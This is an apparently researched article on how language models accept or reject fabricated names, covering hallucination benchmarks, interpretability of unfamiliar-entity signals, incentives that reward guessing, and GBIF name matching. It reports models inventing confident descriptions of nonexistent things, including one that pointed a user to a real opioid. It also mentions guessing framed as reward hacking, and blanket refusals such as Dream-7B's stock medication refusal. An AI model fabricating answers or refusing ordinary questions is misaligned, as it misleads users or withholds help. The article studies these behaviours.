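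Most of the models did badly. Among those trained to follow instructions, Llama 3 8B accepted 96.30% of the names, Ling-mini-2.0 80.20% and Qwen2.5 7B 79.55%. In the original study, which used different names and a different judge, Qwen2.5 7B accepted 64.46% of the mixed names. This 15-point gap for the same model suggests that scores from different reruns can't be reliably compared.

Two diffusion models had much lower acceptance rates, but their replies make the reason unclear. Dream-7B accepted 47.95%. It often gave a stock reply that it could not provide information on medications, which would have been the same for a real drug such as aspirin. Guo and Tan regard its success as a false positive caused by oversensitive safety training. LLaDA2.0-mini accepted 39.25%, and two stock openings account for 861 of its 1,215 refusals. The more common one begins "As of now, there is no...". Guo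 and Tan can't tell whether the model is better at judging its own uncertainty or has learned to refuse more often. Using new names for every run prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it could still learn to refuse by habit.

Ling-mini-2.0 refused in more varied ways, and some of its refusals would be risky in practice. In response to a prompt about an invented medicine called "staxom nasal", the model suggested that the user meant Stadol, a real opioid painkiller. Such a correction helps if the user has misspelled a real name, but this medicine did not exist, and the suggestion could lead someone to the wrong drug.

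*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applied the task to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are older than most of the models in the original study, so its results add little about the strongest models of 2026. Those models may do better than GPT-4o did, since some 2025 models rejected nearly all the invented bacteria, but the 2025 models had easier names and an "NA" option.

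### Could some of the fakes be real?

The answer key depends on looking names up in ITIS, which contains more than 145,000 taxonomic records according to Bang and colleagues. Biologists have described roughly two million species, so ITIS may lack many real ones.

For a purely random swap the risk is small. Suppose that a genus has 50 real species that ITIS lacks, and that a tester draws an epithet at random from a pool of 50,000. The chance of hitting one of the 50 is

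50 ÷ 50,000 = 0.1%,

or about two names in a set of 2,000.

However, real names follow patterns, so a swap can produce another real name. Some epithets, such as *californicus*, recur across hundreds of genera, and a tester who draws from a list of species will pick them often. Taxonomists also move species between genera, and the epithet normally moves too, as it did with *Metamycoplasma arthritidis*. A swap between two related genera can therefore recreate a species' former name. That name would be a synonym, and a model that described the organism would be right.

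Spelling could also make the check miss a real species. When taxonomists move a species to a genus of a different gender, they change the ending of an adjectival epithet to match. An exact search for a name ending in *-us* would miss the same name ending in *-a*, so a swapped name with the wrong ending could pass as invented even if ITIS listed the species under the correct spelling. A stricter test would search several broader registries, allow for variant endings, and distinguish a failed lookup from a missing name.

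By the benchmark's own definition, a real name in the set matters only if the model saw it in training, because otherwise any description would still be made up. If the model did see the name, a correct description counts as a false acceptance, so the error penalizes the models that know the most.

The effect also grows as models improve. If 20 of the 2,000 animal names were real, they could account for at most 20 of GPT-4o's roughly 1,364 false acceptances, a negligible share, but up to 20 of Llama 3.1 405B's about 218 (9%). A model with a measured false acceptance rate of 1% might have made no mistakes, because all 20 names it accepted could be real.

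## PhantomBench: asking whether a thing exists and asking about it

The HalluLens prompts presuppose that an invented species exists, while the main prompt in the test of invented bacteria warned models that a name might not be real. The two tests also used different names, so comparing them can't show how much the wording mattered. *PhantomBench*, which Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen of the University of British Columbia released in June 2026, asks models both kinds of question about the same names. On average, six models accepted 16.2% of the names as real when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it was.

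The benchmark also extends the test beyond taxonomy. Its more than 60,000 fabricated names include diseases, legal terms, film festivals and battles, but no set of species names.

### Building names from real parts

Jung and Gonen distinguish terms, which are general concepts such as "nuclear chemistry", from entities, which are mostly particular events. They make a new term in three steps.

1. Collect the words that occur in real medical, scientific and legal terms.
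2. Blend some of these words in pairs. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule".
3. Replace half of the words in a real term with real or blended words. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

When the replacement is a real word, it can produce phrases such as "levamisole dermatitis" or "hemophilia lymphoma". For entities, Jung and Gonen take a phrase common in real names, such as "Battle for", and attach a rarer word or phrase from the same category. This produces names like "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

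They then search for every name in Dolma, a collection of text for training language models. It contains more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, books and other sources. They discard any name that occurs even once, in any of four capitalization patterns. This search covers more names than a registry does, because people write about many things that no database lists. Dolma is also the main training corpus of OLMo-7B, an open model, so a tester can confirm that a name was missing from that model's main corpus.

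The check can miss real things because Dolma ends in 2023 and an exact search doesn't find names that people usually write slightly differently. A phrase made of real words can also mean something even if nobody has written it before. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor would understand "levamisole dermatitis". Species names are different, since knowing what *Penapis* and *lusitanica* mean doesn't show that a Portuguese *Penapis* exists.

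Two people rated a sample of the names on a five-point scale. They rated the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones (3.89 against 3.50, a difference that could be chance), but the invented entities as less specific than real ones (2.64 against 3.62). A vague name such as "Delta Air train crash" makes it easier for a model to describe some real event instead.

### Existence questions and presupposing questions

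Jung and Gonen used four basic kinds of prompt, about a thing's existence, meaning, date and place. "When did the event 'Battle for Wagner' take place?" presupposes that there was such a battle, while "Is there anything called 'Battle for Wagner'?" does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each reply as an abstention or not. On a sample of 120 replies, its labels matched those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched one another.

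These are the false acceptance rates, in percent, of the six models that answered questions about every name. Each of the 17 sources of names has equal weight.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
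| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

All six models accepted more names when asked about meaning than about existence. Gemma 3 raises the averages, but without it the rate still more than doubles, from 10.2% to 22.8%.

Some stronger models had much larger gaps. On a subset of 1,060 terms, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted 30 (2.83%) when asked whether they existed and 371 (35.00%) when asked what they meant, so it explained at least 341 terms that it did not accept when asked whether they existed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, wrongly accepted 4.06% when asked about existence and 72.68% when asked about place.

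Some models showed almost no gap. On a subset of 1,200 entities, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29.33% when asked about existence and 28.59% when asked about meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entity rates were 7.41% and 7.92%, and the rates for dates and places were even lower. Llama also declined 83% of the short Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, so it may just tend not to give dates and places, whatever the subject.

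Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a prompt presupposes that something exists. That fits most of the results, but it can't fully explain them. Asking when a battle took place presupposes the battle at least as strongly as asking what its name refers to, yet the average rate of false acceptance is lower for dates than for meanings. Jung and Gonen think the rates differ because a date or place has to be specific, while a question about meaning allows many plausible answers. Prompts about a term's origin, uses and related concepts support this, because they also allow loose answers and produced more false acceptances than prompts about dates and places.

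With terms, a model may also just be interpreting the phrase. If it defines "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole and adds no caveat, it has probably failed the test. This may explain much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap, since it accepted only 2.26% of the same terms when asked for a date. It can't explain the results for gpt-oss-20b, which supplied places for most of the terms.

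The scoring may also make the rates for dates and places look too low. Jung and Gonen class a reply as abstention if it declines to give a date but still presupposes that the thing exists, for example by saying that the concept did not emerge at any particular time.

The question "Does the term actually exist?" also suggests doubt, so a low rate on existence questions may partly reflect the tendency Wang and colleagues found in their test to reject anything unproven.

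Still, the results make the wording of the questions a more likely reason why GPT-4o did much worse on bacteria in HalluLens than in the test by Münch and colleagues.

Researchers had noticed the problem before. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) was an early paper on verifying presuppositions in question answering, and *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) reported that models had the knowledge that the sun has no eyes but still failed when asked how many it has. Newer models handle such simple questions easily, as Shafiei and colleagues note, so later tests are larger or harder. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) generated about 178,000 questions for *KG-FPQ* by altering true facts, and *HopRefusalBench* (2026) puts false premises into multi-step questions for models that can search.

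### Real words and coined words

Models accepted swapped species names in HalluLens more often than wholly invented business names, and the medical terms in *PhantomBench* follow a similar pattern. One set recombines the names of diseases, as in "hemophilia lymphoma" and "myelopathy carcinomas". A second set includes coined words such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". When asked whether the terms exist, the six models accepted an average of 22% of the first set and 10% of the second. When asked what the terms mean, they accepted 47% and 22%.

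The difference nearly disappears for dates, at 21% and 18%. Familiar words seem to make a model more likely to confirm that a term exists and much more likely to define it, but only slightly more likely to invent a history for it.

### Larger and more specialised models

Larger models sometimes did worse. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the false acceptance rate, averaged over the four basic prompts and both kinds of name, fell from 21.4% for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 7.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 18.3% at 32 billion. The rate for Meta's Llama rose from 8.2% at 8 billion parameters to 21.7% at 70 billion.

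The 70B model also did worse than the 8B one in HalluLens, but larger models generally did better on the invented bacteria, so size is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. This comparison includes only seven models, and the increases may come from differences in training.

When asked whether fake terms existed, the 70B Llama accepted slightly fewer than the 8B one (10.85% against 14.34%). But when asked what the terms meant, it accepted almost twice as many as the 8B model (50.94% against 26.42%). A model with more information may be better at both recognizing fake terms and explaining them as if they were real.

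Specialist training lowered the false acceptance rate in one case and raised it in two. The figures are again percentages, for terms from each model's own field.

| Field | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.13 | MedGemma 4B: 47.22 |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.79 | BioMistral 7B: 76.02 |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.79 | SaulLM 7B: 89.69 |

Even MedGemma accepted almost half of the invented medical terms. The results give no reason to assume that a model trained on zoological literature would be better at rejecting *Penapis lusitanica*, and such a model might write a more convincing description of it.

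### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did badly on questions that presuppose existence. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger model R1 accepted 9.35% of terms when asked whether they existed, and 66.96% when asked what they meant. But Jung and Gonen did not test the model DeepSeek started from, so we can't tell from these figures whether the reasoning training caused the poor performance.

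Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AbstentionBench*. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, and tested two reasoning models against the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer.

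Most of these questions don't involve invented names. Many omit information the model needs, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. One dataset does include fictional species, but it supplies facts about related species, and the model has to detect when those facts are insufficient. The result is good evidence that this kind of training can make models overconfident, but only indirect evidence about whether they accept fabricated names.

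The two studies seem to disagree about longer reasoning. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy on mathematics and science rose, while its abstention stayed the same or fell. In PhantomBench, gpt-oss-20b did better at medium reasoning effort than at low. For example, it supplied a place for 72.68% of terms at low effort and 43.85% at medium.

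However, these rates include only finished replies, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space. On that prompt it finished 260 of 1,060 replies and accepted the term in 114 of them. Had it finished the other 800, the rate could have been anywhere between

114 ÷ 1,060 = 11% and (114 + 800) ÷ 1,060 = 86%.

The apparent improvement is therefore weak evidence that more reasoning helps.

Reasoning models can do very well when a prompt raises the possibility that a name is false. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b accepted only about 4% of terms when asked whether they existed, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-120b, which also reason before answering, were among the best at rejecting invented bacteria. Perhaps a model uses its reasoning to check whether a thing exists only when the prompt raises the question, and otherwise assumes it exists and works out an answer. None of these studies tested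 that explanation directly, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that general instructions on when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, without a significant increase in needless abstentions.

### Abstentions that contain false claims

A model can decline to describe an invented thing and still mislead the user. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions. In 23 of them (35.9%), the model made specific claims about something related. In 11 of the 64 (17.2%), at least some of those claims were false or referred to something else that does not exist.

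When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", for instance, Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event appeared to be well documented. It then offered a 2017 incident in which a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane. Anyone who half-remembered the name of a real event would probably take that as the answer.

The sample is small, and if it was random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%. Still, a low false acceptance rate overstates how trustworthy the replies are. The same risk applies to species, because a model that rejects *Penapis lusitanica* may then describe a "similar" bee it has also made up.

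### Rare things that do exist

The tests of invented species had no control group of equally obscure real species. *PhantomBench* has such a group for terms and entities. Jung and Gonen collected rare real names, found no more than 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, found at least 500 times. They measured how often eight models abstained on each group, using four kinds of prompt and two kinds of name, for a total of 64 combinations of model, prompt and name type.

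Across these combinations, abstention on fabricated names correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322). When models abstained on common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed and declined only to give its date or place. This may partly explain the weaker correlation.

Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use fabricated names in place of rare real ones to study how models behave. That is reasonable for comparing models or prompts, because a model that abstains much more than another on invented diseases will probably abstain more on rare diseases too.

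The two rates can be correlated without being equal. Suppose a model abstained on 80%, 60% and 40% of invented names with three different prompts, and on 40%, 30% and 20% of rare real ones. The correlation would be 1, although the model abstained twice as often on the invented names. A false acceptance rate from PhantomBench is therefore not an estimate of how often a model makes things up about rare diseases. The correlation also doesn't show whether the answers about rare things were correct, because Jung and Gonen compared only how often and in what way models abstained.

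The similarity is also partly bad news, because a good model would abstain on invented diseases but answer questions about rare ones when it had the information. A model that treats both groups alike is probably responding to how unfamiliar a name is, which can't distinguish a new species from a fake one. Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps chatbots abstain on invented names but warn that it may not prevent errors about rare things.

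### How often the models of late 2026 guess

The newest models in PhantomBench date from 2025. More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but they measure something else. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe questions drawn from authoritative sources, each with a single correct answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, for example. Models have no access to tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is

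wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

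Each percentage is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, and it gave wrong answers to about 5% of the whole test. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is about 17%. The scores also aren't comparable with those from 2025, because the current version of the test has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*) and leaves out questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

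The results show that some of the strongest models of late 2026 still guess about half the time when they don't know the answer, while others rarely do. The results don't measure how often any of these models would accept a fabricated name, because coal coke exists and the question about it has an answer. The two abilities can differ greatly. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% on the 2025 version of AA-Omniscience, yet it rejected nearly all the invented bacteria.

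## How a model registers that a name is unfamiliar

A model's replies show which names it accepts, but not why. With open models, researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it reads a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) for the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They found one internal signal that is mostly active on names the model has facts about, and another that is mostly active on names it has no facts about. Strengthening the second signal made a small model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

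### Finding the two signals

At each layer of its network, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a pattern and each a is the strength of that pattern. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x closely with as few patterns as possible, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. People can often work out what a pattern represents by reading the passages where it is active. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found one that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain facts. Each pattern is a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers can shift the activations in that direction and see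 how the model's replies change.

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They prompted two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, for facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. The films and cities in both groups are real, so "unknown" means unknown to the model.

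They then gave each direction a score:

score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active.

The best direction for unknown names was the one with the highest minimum score across the four types of name. Reversing the subtraction gave the best direction for known names. Both came from the middle layers of the network. In the smaller Gemma, the unknown-name signal was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and on slightly altered famous names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

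As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and added Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of new songs on which the signal was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name signal | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-name signal | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The signals respond in the expected direction, but the unknown-name signal missed almost half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, because songwriters reuse common phrases.

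Ferrando and colleagues compared these signals with the probability the model had given to each token and found correlations of at most 0.07, so the improbability of the text alone can't explain the signals.

### Strengthening and removing the signals

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the signals affect replies by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of one direction to its activations while it reads a question. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined to answer some of them without steering. When they strengthened the unknown-name signal, the model declined almost all of them, for all four types of name. When they removed the signal's direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer.

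Strengthening the known-name signal had a weaker effect and reduced refusals only slightly, though it could still change individual replies. Gemma normally declined to say anything about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the signal was strengthened.

Gemma's answers about the real player Leo Barnhorst changed with the amount of steering. Gemma had no reliable facts about him and, without steering, replied that he was born in Berlin. With moderate steering towards "unknown", it replied that it lacked the information. With much stronger steering, it began to describe a soccer player called Leo Barnhart.

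The directions came from the base model, before Google had trained it to chat. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusals. The signal also affects how the model looks up facts. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, fetch facts about a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name signal made them attend less to known names too.

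This is good evidence that the unknown-name signal can cause abstention, at least in the smallest model. How much it matters in ordinary use is less clear, because the main experiments used pushes about twice the size of the activations. The effects were also weaker in the other two models, and in Llama the known-name signal did not reduce refusals. A model that has the signal may not be able to report it. When asked "Are you sure you know the player …?", the smaller Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no facts about.

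### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

Researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. As Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) summarise it in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, the model defaults to "can't answer" whenever a user asks it something, but a familiar name activates signals for known entities that suppress this response.

The Anthropic team asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and said it could find no record of him. It answered the same question about Michael Jordan with "Basketball", because signals linked to his name had suppressed the "can't answer" response. When the researchers artificially strengthened the known-answer signals in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

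The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-name signals, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those signals enough, the model declined to answer.

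The account is incomplete. The interventions had to be large. Strengthening the unknown-name signals was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, although the equivalent change had worked in Gemma.

### What a half-familiar species name might do

Ferrando and colleagues did not test scientific names, so applying their findings to species is an inference. *Mycobacterium ferrum*, one of the invented bacteria, has a well-known genus and a made-up epithet. Early attention heads merge the parts of a name into its last token, so information about *Mycobacterium* should be available once the model has processed *ferrum*. If the genus is enough to activate the known-name signal, it could suppress the refusal, as Karpathy's name did. Later heads would then retrieve facts about the genus, and the reply would present them as facts about the species.

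That would help explain why models accepted swapped species names so often. But "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" are also half familiar, and they activated the unknown-name signal. The changed number may stand out because "12 Angry Men" appears many times in the training data, while a large genus has so many epithets, most of them rare, that one more is not conspicuous. Researchers could test this on an open model by measuring both signals on swapped names and on equally obscure real species.

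### Confidence is a poor guide to false presuppositions

Wagner (2026) argues in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that whether an answer is likely to be right is separate from whether the question can be answered at all. A model could catch fabricated names more simply by abstaining whenever it has low confidence in its answer, but in Wagner's view this mixes up the two.

Wagner tested two ways of telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones on five open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. One was the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer. The other was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Wagner scored both by AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

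On SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, confidence scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and the probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99. But most of the probe's success could have come from the wording. A classifier given only the questions' words scored 0.87, because many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical and use different vocabulary.

CREPE, a set of questions people asked on Reddit, is a fairer test because the questions with a false presupposition, about a quarter of the set, otherwise resemble the rest. Confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, the probe 0.69 to 0.73, and the words alone 0.59. The models evidently carry a little internal information about false presuppositions that their confidence doesn't reflect.

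Invented names are a partial exception. Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about made-up countries and prominent real ones, and the model was less confident in its answers about the made-up ones. Confidence separated the two groups with a score of 0.90. But because the real countries were prominent, this result can't show whether confidence would separate a made-up country from an obscure real one.

Wagner also tried using the probe to decide when a model should challenge a question. Llama 3.1 8B answered 120 CREPE questions with false presuppositions and 120 without.

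| Instruction | False presuppositions challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0% | 0% |
| Look for a false assumption in every question | 74% | 57% |
| Look for one only when the probe suggests it | 42% | 14% |

Telling the model to look for false assumptions made it challenge sound questions too, much as Wang and colleagues found with questions about cancer. With the probe, it challenged fewer questions. Since the two groups of questions were the same size, the share of its challenges aimed at false assumptions rose from about 56% to 75%. Wagner's claim that this "triples challenge precision" overstates the gain.

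### The same question with a fictional name

To avoid differences in wording, Itai and colleagues changed only the name in each question. One of their examples pairs "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. They averaged a model's activations over the fictional versions of 64 such pairs and subtracted the average over the real versions. The resulting direction should mostly reflect the change of name.

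Itai and colleagues then steered two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 128 new pairs. Qwen normally replied that the "Eco Tough-Guys" were not a recognised baseball team. When they subtracted the direction in a middle layer, Qwen said the team's last no-hitter was on June 15th, 2023. Adding the direction in some middle layers made Qwen abstain more often on both fictional and real names. Steering can therefore lower the false acceptance rate while raising the false refusal rate, without making the model any better at distinguishing real names from fictional ones.

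The direction also overlaps slightly with the one for refusing harmful requests. Their cosine similarity was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Subtracting the harmful-request direction led Qwen to name an actress who had supposedly played Susie Trenton, a character who doesn't exist. Itai and colleagues warn that reducing needless abstention might likewise weaken a model's safety behaviour.

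### Why models guess anyway

If a model has some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar, it could abstain much more often than it does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and scoring reward guessing.

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the resulting model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The habitats of obscure beetles are probably a similar case, although a beetle's genus gives more of a clue to its habitat than a person's name gives to their birthday.

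Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a model with a 20% chance of guessing a beetle's country of origin correctly will average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining.

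| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7.0 |

Without a penalty, guessing always beats abstaining, however small the chance of success. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score of an answer is then

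p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, made the case against accuracy-based scoring again in *Nature*.

Their argument seems even stronger for presuppositions. If every question on a test has a correct answer, everything the questions ask about exists, so training a model to do well on such tests doesn't reward it for questioning whether a named entity exists.

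*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, that the model can't retrieve the fact and that training rewards it for answering instead of abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. Their argument therefore doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. The study compares unanswerable questions with questions about obscure but real things, because a model can retrieve about equally little in both cases but the honest reply is different.

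### Unfamiliar names can belong to real species

None of these experiments isolates a signal for existence. The unknown-name signal in Gemma came from real players, films, cities and songs that the model had no facts about. In another of Wagner's experiments, the "unknown" places included Nauru and Comoros, both real countries, and a model that gave the capital of either was marked wrong even if the capital was right. A detector based on Gemma's activations still separated known from unknown places almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but it can't have been detecting whether the places exist.

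Itai and colleagues paired fictional names with names from questions that people had typed into Google, and many of those names were probably well known. They also had another model check the fictional names, but asked it only whether each belonged to a "real notable entity". The direction they found may therefore partly separate famous names from unfamiliar ones.

The difference between an unfamiliar name and a nonexistent species matters a great deal, because most species are obscure and taxonomists keep naming more. A model trained only on text from before 2012 would have had no record of either *Penapis larraini*, a real bee that was already living in Chile, or *Penapis lusitanica*, an invented name.

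## How the biodiversity database GBIF matches misspellings, synonyms and unknown names

A registry lookup may return a result for both *Penapis larraini*, the real bee, and *Penapis lusitanica*, the invented one. Name services must handle misspellings and gaps in their own lists, so when they can't find a species they often return the closest entry. For *Penapis lusitanica*, that would probably be the genus *Penapis*. A program that checks only whether there was a match would treat the invented bee as real.

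The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) runs a widely used service for matching names of organisms. GBIF is an international network that collects occurrence records, each of which documents an organism at a particular place and time. *A more comprehensive Catalogue of Life now Live!* (Banki and Plata, 2025) puts the total at more than 3.5 billion records. Museums, researchers and amateur naturalists submit records under many different names, so GBIF matches every name to a shared taxonomy, a list of names sorted into genera, families and larger groups. Any program can use the same matching service through GBIF's API, a set of web addresses that return data instead of web pages.

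### From a typed name to a match

GBIF describes the matching process on its data blog. In outline, it has five steps.

1. A parser splits the name into genus, epithet, author and year.
2. The service sets the author and year aside, because people write them in so many ways. "L." and "Linnaeus", for instance, are the same person.
3. It searches the taxonomy for names with the same or a similar spelling. These are the candidates.
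4. It scores each candidate on its classification, author, status (such as accepted name or synonym) and rank (such as species or genus).
5. It returns the candidate with the best score. If no species fits well enough, it may return a larger group instead, or nothing.

A higher-rank match links a name only to a larger group, such as its genus. This suits GBIF's main purpose, because a record of an unlisted beetle is still a record of its genus. *Taxonomy interpretation*, part of GBIF's current documentation, recommends sending a family or at least a kingdom with each name to help the service choose between similar candidates and find a suitable larger group.

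In 2015, a GBIF developer explained the scoring in reply to a complaint by rdmpage (2014), *Taxon match fuzzy considered harmful*. Only an identical spelling scores well by itself; a similar one needs further support, mostly from the classification. Accepted names get a small bonus and doubtful ones a small penalty, and the score rises if no other candidate comes close. A mismatch between kingdoms lowers the score more than one between orders, and the service is especially strict about confusing animals with plants.

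The result is a confidence value from 0 to 100, which GBIF's *Class NameUsageMatch* defines as the confidence "that the lookup was correct". It measures how well an entry fits the query, not the probability that the species exists.

### Two versions of the response

GBIF offers two versions of the matching service, and a program written for one can misread the other.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
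| Field for the name | `name` | `scientificName` |
| Matched name | Top level of the response | Inside `usage` |
| Match type and confidence | Top level | Inside `diagnostics` |
| Larger groups | Separate fields for kingdom, family and so on | A list called `classification` |
| Taxonomy | GBIF's own, called the backbone | A choice of several, with the backbone as the default |

Putting the name in the right field matters most. In the GBIF forum thread *V1 match versus V2 match* (waschulte), a user reported that version 2 found nothing for *Pycnonotus barbatus layardi*, a subspecies of bulbul that version 1 had found. The user had put the name in the field `name`, which version 2 doesn't use, and version 2 gave no error message.

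Both versions use the same four main match types. rOpenSci's *taxonomic names*, a guide to GBIF's package for the programming language R, explains them roughly as follows:

- `EXACT` means that the taxonomy contains the binomial as typed, whoever its author is.
- `FUZZY` means that it contains a similar name, so the query may be a misspelling or a variant.
- `HIGHERRANK` usually means that the name is missing, or that it wasn't the name of a species to begin with.
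- `NONE` means that the service found no main match.

### Six queries

The table shows how the service handles six kinds of name. Responses marked "documented" come from software documentation, and those marked "archived" come from a saved run. The illustrative rows show what GBIF's rules would produce and are not recorded responses.

| Query | Response | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted name: *Carcharodon carcharias* | `EXACT`, accepted species | 99 | Documented, version 2 |
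| Synonym: *Lalage newtoni* | `EXACT`, synonym of *Coracina newtoni* | 98 | Documented, version 1 |
| Misspelling: *Porpidia contrapoenda* | `FUZZY`, *Porpidia contraponenda* | 95 | Archived, version 1 |
| Real genus, unlisted epithet: *Acacia contriva* | `HIGHERRANK`, *Acacia* | Not shown | Archived, version 1 |
| Wholly invented name: *Solispira lumina* | `NONE` | Not applicable | Illustrative |
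| Homonym: *Agathis montana* | `NONE` or `HIGHERRANK` for the name alone; the conifer if the query adds the kingdom Plantae | Not applicable | Illustrative |

GBIF's example for version 2 is the great white shark, *Carcharodon carcharias*. The response includes the shark's full classification and its Red List category, "vulnerable".

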